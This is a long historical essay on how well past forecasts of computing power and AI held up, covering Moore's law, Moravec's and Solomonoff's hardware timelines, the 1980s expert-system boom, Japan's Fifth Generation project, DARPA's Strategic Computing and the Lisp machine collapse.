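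Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. Fred Shapiro, the editor of a dictionary of quotations, writes in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest source he found was a 1981 book of mistaken predictions. IBM says that someone misunderstood a 1953 speech to shareholders. In that speech, Watson's son said the company had shown its plans for one model, the 701, to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. The IEEE Computer Society also calls the 1943 version "probably apocryphal".

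Better-documented remarks of this kind come from Britain. In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and head of the National Physical Laboratory, thought it very possible that one machine could solve all the problems the whole country gave it, as quoted in Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015). A few years later the mathematician Douglas Hartree told Lord Bowden, who had just joined a computer manufacturer, that the three machines then under construction could do every calculation Britain would ever need. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) quotes a 1969 lecture in which Bowden told this story and added that Hartree used to tell it against himself. Both men were mainly wrong about demand. They were thinking of the calculations scientists already wanted, and did not foresee how many new uses people would find once computing was cheap.

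The prediction of a computer the size of a skyscraper is the hardest to trace. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a 2007 book about AI, says on the Foresight Institute's website that the engineer Vannevar Bush predicted an electronic brain would be as big as the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. Hall gives no source, and other writers credit a similar remark to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. Whoever made the prediction was probably imagining a machine with one vacuum tube for each nerve cell. Ten billion tubes would fill about 560,000 ENIACs, which at 150 kilowatts each would draw about 83 gigawatts, more than ten times what the power stations at Niagara can produce. The estimate was therefore too low for a machine made of tubes, and it went out of date because engineers stopped using them.

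Some forecasters did expect computers to stay large and expensive. According to Snopes, futurists often imagined a few enormous, expensive machines that answered difficult questions for everybody. Gizmodo found a genuine 1970 book that discussed shrinking chips but still predicted computers that would fill a room. However, a photograph said to show a 1954 idea of the home computer, complete with steering wheel, is a hoax, according to Gizmodo's *Computers the size of a room (1970)*.

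A list of such quotations can't show how often forecasters were too cautious, because people collect the remarks that now look funny. They rarely quote John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's designers, who told a meeting of engineers in November 1962 that everyone would have a computer in a decade or so. He was working on a pocket model at the time, according to Realtime1960s' *Inventor Mauchly Predicts the Future*. But in 1984 only about 8 percent of American households had a computer, and the share did not reach half until about 2000. With AI, critics instead collect the boldest forecasts of Simon and Minsky. Together, the two lists suggest that experts underestimate hardware and overestimate AI, whether or not that is true.

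### Forecasts with numbers

Moore had only a few years of data when he made his forecast in 1965. At the time, circuits were cheapest to make with roughly 64 components on a chip. He expected that number to double every year for ten years, reaching about 65,000. In 1975 he reported that improvements in manufacturing and circuit design had borne out his forecast, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The slower rate he predicted that year also held up. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 2.05 years.

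Moore helped found Intel in 1968, so he was part of the industry whose progress he predicted. Chip companies planned around his predicted rate and spent whatever they needed to keep up with it, so the Computer History Museum calls his prediction self-fulfilling. Intel could also help make forecasts about its own products come true. Around 1990, Intel's David House forecast new processor generations in 1993, in 1996 and by the turn of the century, in a prediction quoted by the US National Academies. The processors came out in 1993, 1995 and 2000.

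Forecasters outside the chip companies had less control over the result. Turn's *Computers in the 1980s* (1974), a paper for the RAND Corporation, projected the speed, size, cost and power consumption of circuits from 1975 to 1990, and used these projections to estimate how fast whole processors would be. His book with the same main title also reported a US Navy forecast that a 100-MIPS processor would cost $50,000, or $500 per MIPS, by about 1985. In the late 1980s, a trade magazine quoted by the National Academies still put the desktop price at $2,000 per MIPS and predicted that it would drop to $500 by 1990 or 1991. That prediction was right, as Sun sold a 12.5-MIPS workstation in 1990 for $4,995, or $400 per MIPS. The Navy's forecast was therefore about five years too early.

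Consultants to the US Air Force did better with small machines. In 1974 they expected that by 1985 a microcomputer with 32 to 64 kilobytes of memory would cost $300 to $700 in 1974 dollars. Commodore sold one with 64 kilobytes for $595 in 1982, or about $300 in 1974 dollars, but without the half-megabyte of extra storage in the forecast. The consultants were worse at predicting which technologies would be used. They expected minicomputers to store data in magnetic bubbles by 1983 and the largest archives to use holograms, but ordinary magnetic disks improved so quickly that neither became common. The few groups that made such forecasts also read each other's reports, and one forecaster warned in 1975 that they might all make the same mistake.

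Some forecasts were much too bold. Boehm (1968), in *Third-Generation Computer Trends*, another RAND paper, expected computers by 1975 to be 200 times faster, 1,000 times smaller and 500 times cheaper. If he was comparing them with the machines of 1968, he was far off. Between 1967 and 1975, the processors of the PDP-10 line became less than five times faster, and the price of a MIPS fell by a factor of 2.8. Turn (1975), in *Computer Systems Technology Forecast*, more cautiously expected an improvement of "at least one order of magnitude" by the 1980s. This was correct, but almost any rapid improvement would have met that forecast.

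### Moravec's million dollars

Moravec based his 1976 forecast on his chart of transistor prices, which had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. They had sometimes fallen faster, as in the early 1960s, when transistors became cheap enough for portable radios and manufacturers competed on price and produced huge quantities for the new mass market. He thought pocket calculators and digital watches were going through the same change, and that processors would be next as companies put them into washing machines, televisions and cars. He therefore expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in the first five years and tenfold in the next five.

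He took his starting price from the LSI-11, a small DEC processor with 4K of memory that sold for under $500 in large quantities. Another $500 would buy 32K more memory. He wrote that the result would be a respectable machine somewhat less powerful than a KA10. A million dollars would buy a thousand of these machines in 1976. If prices fell a thousandfold by 1986, the same money would buy the equivalent of a million, about the computing power he thought human intelligence required.

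Later prices show how far off this was. The table assumes $20,000 per MIPS for the mid-1980s and $2,000 for the late 1980s. The first figure is roughly the price of DEC's MicroVAX II in 1985 and is consistent with what Moravec later recalled. For the KA10, the table uses its average speed of 0.38 MIPS.

| | Cost of a KA10's speed | KA10s for $1 million | Moravec's price was too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
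| Moravec's forecast for 1986 | $1 | 1,000,000 | |
| Workstations, mid-1980s | $7,600 | about 130 | a factor of 7,600 |
| Desktop computers, late 1980s | $760 | about 1,300 | a factor of 760 |

Adjusting for inflation would roughly halve these errors. Even so, a million dollars in the late 1980s bought about as much computing power as Moravec thought it could buy in 1976.

Prices had fallen in between, so Moravec's starting price must have been much too low. The LSI-11 was a bare circuit board that handled 16 binary digits at a time, compared with the KA10's 36, and its $1,000 price did not include a power supply, a cabinet or a disk. In the same year, DEC's engineers hoped to build a complete system of about the KA10's speed for a fifth of what a processor then cost, or very roughly $40,000. A drop from $40,000 to $760 in a dozen years is a fall by a factor of about 50. By this reckoning,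 Moravec set his starting price about 40 times too low and overestimated the fall in prices by a factor of about 20, and the two errors multiplied.

The price he expected in 1986 arrived around 1998, when a $1,000 personal computer could run at several hundred MIPS. His mass market did appear, but it did not cause the sudden collapse in prices he expected. He was also wrong about some of the technologies he thought would take over. He had high hopes for superconducting circuits called Josephson junctions, but in 1983 IBM gave up its project to build a computer from them.

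Moravec remembered the plan differently in 2004. He wrote that he had first worked it out in 1974 and had expected it to take about ten years and a few billion dollars, an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. That is thousands of times more than the million dollars in the 1976 essay. It is also close to what the hardware would have cost, since a million 1 MIPS machines at $2,000 each come to $2 billion. He may have been recalling an earlier version of the plan, or he may have remembered it as more realistic than it was.

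By the mid-1980s he had become too cautious. He extrapolated the price trend again and expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10 trillion operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In 2017 a graphics card that could do 11 trillion simple calculations per second cost about $700.

Hall's forecast shows how hard it can be to judge a prediction before its date arrives. In 2007 he expected that around 2020, $1,000 would buy about 30 trillion operations per second. Two years later he thought graphics cards had already passed his forecast, because $500 bought about two trillion, but at that price 30 trillion would have cost about $7,500. A card with that speed went on sale for $699 in September 2020, so his first forecast was almost exactly right, at least counting only the price of the card.

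### Why people guess too low

Many people do underestimate computers, and Shannon explained why in 1963. He wrote that people tend to extend the past into the future along a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. He concluded, "Thus our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative" (quoted in Muehlhauser).

Moore's chips show the difference between linear and exponential forecasts. If a chip had 32 components in 1964 and 64 in 1965, someone who expects the count to keep rising by 32 a year predicts 384 components in 1975. Someone who expects it to keep doubling every year predicts 65,536. Their forecasts for 1966 are 96 and 128, so the linear forecast looks reasonable for the first year or two.

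The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, tested this by showing people series of numbers or graphs and asking them to estimate later values by intuition. In one task, an index of pollution rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and participants estimated its value five years later. The correct answer is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and the error was larger for series that grew faster. Neither instruction about exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved the estimates. Researchers now call this tendency to underestimate exponential growth bias.

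It probably explains much of what the public and journalists expected of computers. It explains professional forecasts less convincingly, because Moore and Moravec did not rely on intuition. They plotted their data on scales where each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line that is easy to extend. Specialists could still choose too low a rate. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, assumed that the cost of computing would halve only every four years.

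Shannon also mentioned a problem that no graph can solve, which is that people cannot foresee sudden changes in how things work. They predict faster trains and dismiss the aeroplane as too fanciful. The Popular Mechanics article is an example. It predicted fewer and better-used vacuum tubes, although Bell Laboratories had announced the transistor the year before.

### Limits that arrived too early or too late

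Forecasters also have to decide when a trend will end. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* (1972), Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology calculated how small a transistor could be and still work. The most serious obstacle was the insulation between the electrode that controls a transistor and the silicon below it. A smaller transistor needs thinner insulation, which breaks down if it is too thin for the voltage across it. They concluded that transistors could shrink to about a tenth the length of the smallest then in use, and that a square centimetre could hold 10 to 100 million of them.

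Many engineers at the time expected a much earlier limit. By about 2000, chips had reached the density Hoeneisen and Mead calculated, when the Pentium 4 had some 19 million transistors per square centimetre. Manufacturers then lowered the voltage, replaced the insulating material and changed the shape of the transistor, and by 2020 Apple was selling a chip with more than 13 billion per square centimetre. The calculation was very good for the transistors it described, but engineers were able to exceed that density by changing the design.

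Forecasters who expected rapid progress to end soon tended to be less accurate. In 1990 Donald Knuth, one of the best-known computer scientists, predicted that computers would double in speed every year until 1995 and that people would then "run out of ideas", according to Low End Mac's *Blast From the Past*. At the same event Gordon Campbell, a chip entrepreneur, expected machines with several microprocessors to reach 100 to 300 million instructions per second in the next decade. By 1999 a single processor could execute well over a billion. The clock speed of Intel's fastest chips, which is the number of elementary steps they can take each second, rose nearly twentyfold, from about 200 megahertz in 1995 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004.

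Clock speeds then almost stopped rising, which the industry itself had not predicted. The 2001 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which chip manufacturers wrote together to plan their research, projected clock speeds of about 5 gigahertz for 2005, 11.5 for 2010 and nearly 29 for 2016. In 2016 a fast desktop processor ran at about 4 gigahertz.

The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage and by the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out that if engineers halve all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, its capacitance halves, the square of the voltage falls to a quarter, and the clock can run twice as fast. Each transistor then uses a quarter of the power. Four times as many fit into the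 same area, so the chip gets no hotter.

This worked for about thirty years. But as voltages approached one volt, engineers could not keep lowering them without making transistors slow or letting too much current leak through when they were off. If the voltage stays the same, halving a transistor's dimensions and doubling its clock speed leaves its power use unchanged. Four times as many transistors then fit in the same area, so they produce four times the heat. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead.

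The number of transistors kept growing, so a forecast based on Moore's law remained roughly right, while a forecast of clock speed was off by a factor of seven. The difference mattered to programmers because a faster clock speeds up any program, but extra processors help only if a program can divide its work between them.

### What systematic tests found

Researchers can avoid the bias of famous quotations by scoring every forecast in a collection. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts in general did at most slightly better than other people, and expertise in the particular subject did not help. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more accurate than predictions of change.

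Computing seems to be an exception. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate the forecasts. They judged about 80 percent of those in computers and communication correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to the steady fall in computing and communication costs, which was already obvious in 1967 and continued because cheaper equipment let more people experiment with it.

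Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that the best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 45 percent of the list was accurate, although Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of it. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. He also notes that nobody asked other experts about the same items in 1967, so it is hard to know how difficult the successful forecasts were.

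Albright's figure does not show whether forecasters underestimated the speed of computing, because a forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere by 2000 counts as equally correct if they already did so in 1980. The economist John Kay (1998) considered speed more directly in *The future is not what it used to be*. He thought that someone who had projected past rates of progress forward from 1966 would have overestimated progress in new materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. This is consistent with Albright's figure, since Kahn and Wiener could have been mostly right about what computers would do by 2000 even if electronics improved faster than its past record suggested.

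Someone can forecast exponential trends in hardware well and still forecast other things badly. Dan Luu, who scored the records of well-known futurists, rated only 7 percent of Ray Kurzweil's predictions accurate. Kurzweil, an inventor, relies heavily on assuming that exponential progress will continue, but he applies that assumption to how people will use technology as well as to the technology itself.

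Statistical tests are more useful for judging the trends themselves. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies. They fitted several simple rules to the data available at a past date, then compared the rules' forecasts with later costs. The best forecasts came from a rule the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. The two rules are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too.

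*How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, by Farmer and François Lafond (2016), then estimated how large forecast errors should be. In its model, the logarithm of the cost falls by the same amount each year on average, but each year also brings a random deviation whose effect is permanent. If the typical yearly deviation is *K* and a forecaster has *m* years of data, the typical error after *t* years is roughly *K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*). The first term comes from new deviations, and the second from error in the forecaster's estimate of the average rate.

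If costs typically deviate from the trend by about 20 percent a year (*K* = 0.2) and the forecaster has ten years of data, the typical error for a forecast ten years ahead is 0.2 × √20, or about 0.9 on the logarithmic scale. That is a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. At twenty years ahead, it is a factor of 4.7. When Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data for 53 technologies, the spread of errors roughly matched the model. However, they had left out technologies whose costs showed no significant fall, so their result applies only to well-established trends. It also can't be used to anticipate the kind of physical limit that stopped clock speeds from rising.

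Moravec had 25 years of price data. With the same yearly deviation, the model implies that a ten-year forecast from those data would typically be off by about a factor of two. His chart pointed to a hundredfold fall in prices by 1986, which was not far from the actual fall of about fiftyfold by the late 1980s. He made his forecast ten times worse by adding a boom in the processor market, and about forty times worse again by pricing a computer as if it were a circuit board.

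## What did the AI boom of the 1980s do to expectations?

Companies began to spend heavily on AI in the early 1980s, long before computers had the power that Moravec thought AI needed. They bought expert systems, narrow, rule-based programs of the kind DENDRAL had pioneered in chemistry. R1, a program that checked orders for computers, persuaded businesses to invest.

### R1

DEC sold its VAX computers as collections of parts. Customers often chose parts that would not work together or left out something essential, so technical editors had to check the orders and write instructions for assembly. Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that this work had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a program made of rules, each of which told it what to do when an order met certain conditions.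 One rule helped decide whether a particular disk could go into a cabinet.

DEC's factories used R1 regularly from January 1980. McDermott (1981) explained in *R1* that a typical computer had about 90 components, but the program had enough knowledge to determine what to do at each step with little search. Its detailed knowledge of one subject let it largely avoid the combinatorial explosion, as Lighthill would have expected.

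Reports of R1's savings differ. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives $25 million a year, while a textbook history quoted by Muehlhauser gives $40 million. The University of Auckland attributes the higher figure to DEC and adds that the system cost many millions to develop. Even $25 million was exceptional for a single system. According to the same textbook, the chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems by 1988 and saving about $10 million a year, or $100,000 per system. But Time reported that for several years R1 was the only commercial example companies could use to judge the technology. By 1988 the AI industry's sales had grown from a few million dollars a year to billions.

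R1 also had maintenance costs that cheaper computers did not reduce. It grew from about 750 rules when DEC received it to 2,500 a few years later, because people had to correct its knowledge and add every new product. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest expense of an expert system. DEC eventually trained its maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. The program later needed expensive rewriting, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

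### Japan's Fifth Generation project

While DEC was learning to maintain R1, a Japanese committee was planning a "fifth generation" of computers for the 1990s. According to JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), these computers should be able to understand speech and pictures, converse in everyday language, and learn and draw inferences as people do. The committee also expected the 1990s to bring powerful portable computers and machines that translated between several languages.

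In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Gaines traced these goals to an expected glut of chips. Manufacturers would soon be able to make more chips than professional customers could use, and only ordinary consumers could absorb the rest. Those consumers would need computers they could use without technical skill, so the industry needed AI.

The project began in April 1982 and measured speed in logical inferences per second. An inference is one step of reasoning, such as concluding from two stored facts that Anna is Ben's grandmother. The plan was for the first machine to make 30,000 inferences a second by the end of 1983, and for a later one, with many processors working in parallel, to eventually reach a billion.

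The government spent 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, on the project over ten years, according to Ishikawa (1993) in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, by ICOT, the institute that ran the project, describes parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system for them, and trial programs for legal reasoning and genetics. Some programs ran hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. Bibel (1992), an outside evaluator, praised these gains in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*.

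The project achieved much of what it planned in parallel computing, but it did not produce a computer that learned or conversed like a person. The committee had been far too optimistic about machine intelligence. It was right about the size of computers, and portable ones became common in the 1990s, although they used ordinary processors and did not derive from the inference machines.

### Strategic Computing and Alvey

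The American response came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, whose *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on AI and the hardware to run it. The program aimed to produce a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second for vision, while the most powerful conventional computers could execute 30 to 40 million. It estimated that its long-range goals would need a trillion. The upper estimate for vision equals Moravec's 100,000 PDP-10s, so a major funder of AI now agreed with him that computer vision was badly short of computing power. The plan cites an experimental robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved down a corridor. The vehicle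 was supposed to reach 60 kilometres per hour, with computers that weighed at most 500 pounds and used less than a kilowatt.

DARPA expected the speed of single processors to rise by only 20 to 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, a thousandfold gain would take 26 years. It therefore relied on machines with as many as 1,000 processors, and it recognised that programmers would have to invent new methods to use them. It set dates and computing requirements for several abilities, which can now be compared with later systems:

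| Ability | DARPA's target | Estimated need, in instructions per second | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision for a vehicle | Reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992 | 10–100 billion | In 2005 Stanford's car Stanley drove a 132-mile desert course with six laptop processors, which together managed very roughly 10 billion |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words, any speaker, by 1992 | 20 billion | In 1997 Dragon's dictation program ran on desktop computers of about 200 million, after training on its owner's voice |
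| Conversation | An assistant that discusses a planning task by 1990 | 1 billion | GPT-3, in 2020, needed about 350 billion operations for each word or part of a word |

The comparison is rough, partly because Stanley relied heavily on lasers and received its route in advance. Even so, DARPA's computing estimates were wrong in both directions. Speech needed perhaps a hundredth of the power DARPA expected, while the first programs that could converse about almost anything needed hundreds or thousands of times more than it expected. All three dates were too early, by about five years for speech, thirteen for the vehicle and thirty for conversation. Language was also among the subjects that forecasters misjudged most in the 1973 Delphi survey.

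The programme did get a vehicle to follow a road in May 1985, at about 3 kilometres per hour. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes the system. DARPA spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993 "before its eventual collapse", according to the defence website War on the Rocks. New spending on AI within the programme ended in 1988, according to the article *AI winter*.

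Britain responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project with the Alvey programme, which restored much of the AI funding that Britain had cut after 1973. Government and industry put about £350 million into joint research on chips, software, AI and user interfaces. Alvey trained many researchers, but it did not make British manufacturers competitive. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies involved in the Fifth Generation plans, bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

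### The warning of 1984

In 1984, when most of this money was still unspent, the American AI society held a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) printed the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale moderated, and John McDermott, who had written R1, was one of the speakers.

Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing collapsed, the Fifth Generation went nowhere, every start-up failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. He said some people called this an "AI Winter". He did not think this scenario, or even a milder version, was likely. Much of it did happen, though less completely and over a longer period. An audience member from a large company said that its AI group was already trying to drop the term.

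Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how the money might disappear. Large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book or two. When these groups produced little, the companies' presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. Schank admitted he had once expected to solve his own research problems in ten years and now doubted he could in fifty.

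John McDermott thought that disappointed customers would simply become better informed. When an audience member asked for successful systems other than R1, he named several but could not say how much money they saved. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected many failures and a shake-out among makers of expert systems and AI machines. He also expected government funding to continue and probably increase, but that forecast failed within four years.

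*AI winter* credits the warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel. He and Schank did criticise expert systems in *Fortune* that year. According to the article, which Muehlhauser quotes, they argued that the products mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper, and that real advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

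Minsky and Schank were largely right that the techniques were old, since work on DENDRAL had started in 1965. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University told the panel that the field had really changed, because researchers now understood how much a program's knowledge mattered. But he thought they had only weak theories of how to use that knowledge, and he criticised the belief that more rules and faster machines would be enough. His example was a system with 30,000 rules, which was also DARPA's target. If Minsky and Schank were right, the boom showed that cheaper hardware had made an old method worth selling, and it was poor evidence that AI was advancing faster.

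### The collapse of the Lisp machine market

Many AI groups bought special computers, called Lisp machines, to develop their programs. Most American AI researchers wrote in Lisp, a language designed for handling symbols and lists. Before a Lisp program adds two items, the computer has to check what type they are, which takes extra instructions on an ordinary processor. A Lisp machine stored a tag with each item to show its type, and checked the tag while it did the addition. It also had circuits that helped it find and reuse memory a program no longer needed.

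Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Xerox were among the main manufacturers of Lisp machines. In the mid-1980s a powerful model cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000, expensive for one person's computer but much cheaper than the PDP-10s that whole laboratories had shared. DARPA rated the machines of 1983 at just over 1 MIPS and thought conventional improvements could eventually make them about 50 times faster. It planned to supply its researchers with common equipment of this kind in the first two years of Strategic Computing.

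A special design gives a computer a fixed speed advantage, which shrinks as ordinary processors improve every year. Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary computer of the same price. If ordinary computers improve by 25 percent a year, in the middle of DARPA's range, they need about seven years to catch up with that model. At 50 percent a year, they need about four. Microprocessor speeds rose by about 50 percent a year from the mid-1980s. Manufacturers of Lisp machines could improve their designs too, but they sold far fewer computers and had less money to spend on each new processor.

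In 1987 Sun introduced a general-purpose workstation rated at 10 MIPS, and by 1990 it was selling a slightly faster one for under $5,000. These ratings exaggerate Sun's advantage over Lisp machines, because an instruction on a Lisp machine often did more work than one on a Sun. But software companies were also getting better at making Lisp run efficiently on ordinary processors, and many customers wanted their finished programs to run on computers they already owned. R1 had always run on DEC's standard machines.

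The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, according to *AI winter*. LMI went bankrupt that year and Symbolics in 1993. By 1992 Intel was selling a desktop processor that ran at more than 50 MIPS, about the speed DARPA had thought Lisp machines might ultimately reach. Weaker demand for expert systems also hurt the manufacturers, but cheap workstations would probably have ended their business even if the boom had continued. In this case, computers became fast and cheap sooner than specialists expected, and those who had designed hardware especially for AI lost money.

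### Did people expect human-level AI?

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products, not human-level AI. The few individual forecasts of human-level AI from those years had little to do with expert systems. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were close to a breakthrough in "genuine intelligence", but most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. In it, Patrick Winston of MIT worried that a fad would create romantic expectations and end in disappointment.

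The 1984 panel also supports this view. John McDermott found that potential customers usually expected less from a program than he did. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had spent the previous weekend discussing AI with members of the public and kept having to suggest more ambitious uses to them. There were exceptions, such as a property developer who told Schank that an expert system held everything a person knew and was "just like a person".

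The government programmes fit Muehlhauser's conclusion less well. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the Japanese committee, wrote in a passage quoted by Gaines that the new computers' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being". Moto-oka was discussing how people would communicate with computers, so he may not have meant every kind of intellectual work. But a machine with all the abilities on JIPDEC's list would have come close to human-level AI, and the committee wanted such machines in wide use during the 1990s. DARPA also promised "human-like" planning and reasoning, though it compared its vehicle's vision and movement only to those of lower animals.

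Muehlhauser is probably right about most companies and their customers. They wanted programs like R1, and many were disappointed because such programs were harder to build and maintain than they had expected. The Japanese planners were much more ambitious. They avoided the term "human-level AI", but they expected computers to understand speech, converse and learn within about a decade. Their failure is therefore evidence about broad forecasts of AI as well as about the market for narrow products.

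## Can the growth of computing power tell us when human-level AI will arrive?

While governments in the 1980s were setting target dates for intelligent machines, a few researchers tried to calculate when such machines would arrive. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, worked out what a computer of that speed would cost, and used the trend in prices to project when it would fall to a price a buyer might pay. If the machine is *G* times too expensive and prices halve every *h* years, the wait is *h* × log₂ *G* years. For example, if a machine is a million times too expensive, its price must halve about 20 times, which takes 40 years if each halving takes two.

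Because the method uses a logarithm, errors in estimating the brain's computing power have a limited effect on the forecast. Underestimating it tenfold shifts the date by only 3.3 halvings, or less than seven years at that rate. An error in the halving time matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. The method also assumes that once the hardware is cheap enough, somebody will know how to program it.

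### Solomonoff's timetable

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $10 million. He expected the price to halve every four years, falling by a factor of about 1,000 in 40 years. He thought at most several thousand creative people were responsible for progress in computer science, and assumed 10,000 machines would be enough to match them. By these estimates, the machines would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025.

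He did not think cheap hardware would be enough. He thought the main bottleneck was developing a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to 50 years, and more probably two to 25. Machines that could improve themselves and read almost any English text might follow five or ten years after that. A few years later, he expected a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for, such as mathematics and science. This is a lower standard than human-level AI. If "a few years" means three, his more probable range puts that machine between about 1995 and 2023.

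Solomonoff then asked what would happen when machines joined the research community. He used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here *c* is the size of the community, counting people and machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on machines, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community. He set *A* at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together the equations give

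dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Growth depends on the square of *c*, so *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. If people spent $10 million a year from 2025 (*R* = 0.1), that would take about 11 years. It would take less than five years with ten times the spending, and about 21 with a tenth. Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped applying, but he thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely. The weak point is the assumption that doubling the number of researchers makes prices fall twice as fast. Chip companies have hired many more researchers since the 1970s, and the doubling time of Moore's law has not shrunk in proportion.

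His four-year halving was much too slow. With a two-year halving, 40 years contain 20 halvings instead of ten, so the cost falls by a factor of a million instead of 1,000. The 10,000 machines would have cost $100 million by 2005. Since *A* would also double, his equations would have reached infinity around 2012.

Correcting only that error would have made Solomonoff's forecast worse, because his starting price was far too low. Moravec (1991) estimated in *The Universal Robot* that matching the brain would take 10 trillion operations per second, or ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. That would have cost $200 billion at the workstation prices of the mid-1980s, about $20,000 per MIPS. Solomonoff added in an afterthought that his $10 million might be three to ten times too low, but by Moravec's estimate it was 20,000 times too low. Prices then fell so fast that Solomonoff's figure for 2025 was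 still too high. The graphics card that cost $699 in 2020 could do 30 trillion operations per second, so enough cards to match 10,000 brains by Moravec's estimate cost about $2.3 million.

Solomonoff was right that a machine would have to learn English, because people could never program in all the ways a word's meaning changes with context. But language models learned English without the general theory he considered the critical step.

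### How fast is a brain?

Three articles in the winter 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus* show how widely estimates of the brain's computing power differed. Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, assumed 100 billion neurons. He reasoned that each one combines about 10,000 incoming signals with the stored state of its connections 100 times a second, which takes roughly 10 million elementary operations per second. The whole brain might therefore need up to 10¹⁸ operations per second. He warned that his figures were uncertain by a factor of about 100, and that a far lower rate might be enough if scientists discovered what the brain's activity represents.

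Waltz (1988), in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, used Schwartz's estimate to calculate when $20 million would buy a computer with the brain's speed and memory. He considered that price affordable because the most expensive supercomputers cost that much. In 1988 it would have bought five Connection Machines, made by his employer, Thinking Machines, which together were about four million times too slow. DARPA aimed to increase computing power a thousandfold in ten years. If that pace continued, $20 million would buy enough speed by 2012. Enough memory would have cost $20 trillion in 1988, but memory prices had been falling tenfold every five years, so he expected it to cost $20 million by 2017.

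Both dates were too early. In 2012 the world's fastest supercomputer, Titan, cost nearly $100 million and performed less than a fiftieth of Schwartz's 10¹⁸ operations per second. By 2020 graphics cards with that total speed cost about $23 million, not counting the computers to hold them. Memory chips cost roughly $5 to $10 a gigabyte in 2017, so the 40 million gigabytes Waltz wanted would have cost at least $200 million. He correctly predicted in a footnote that disks would provide the storage at an affordable price well before then.

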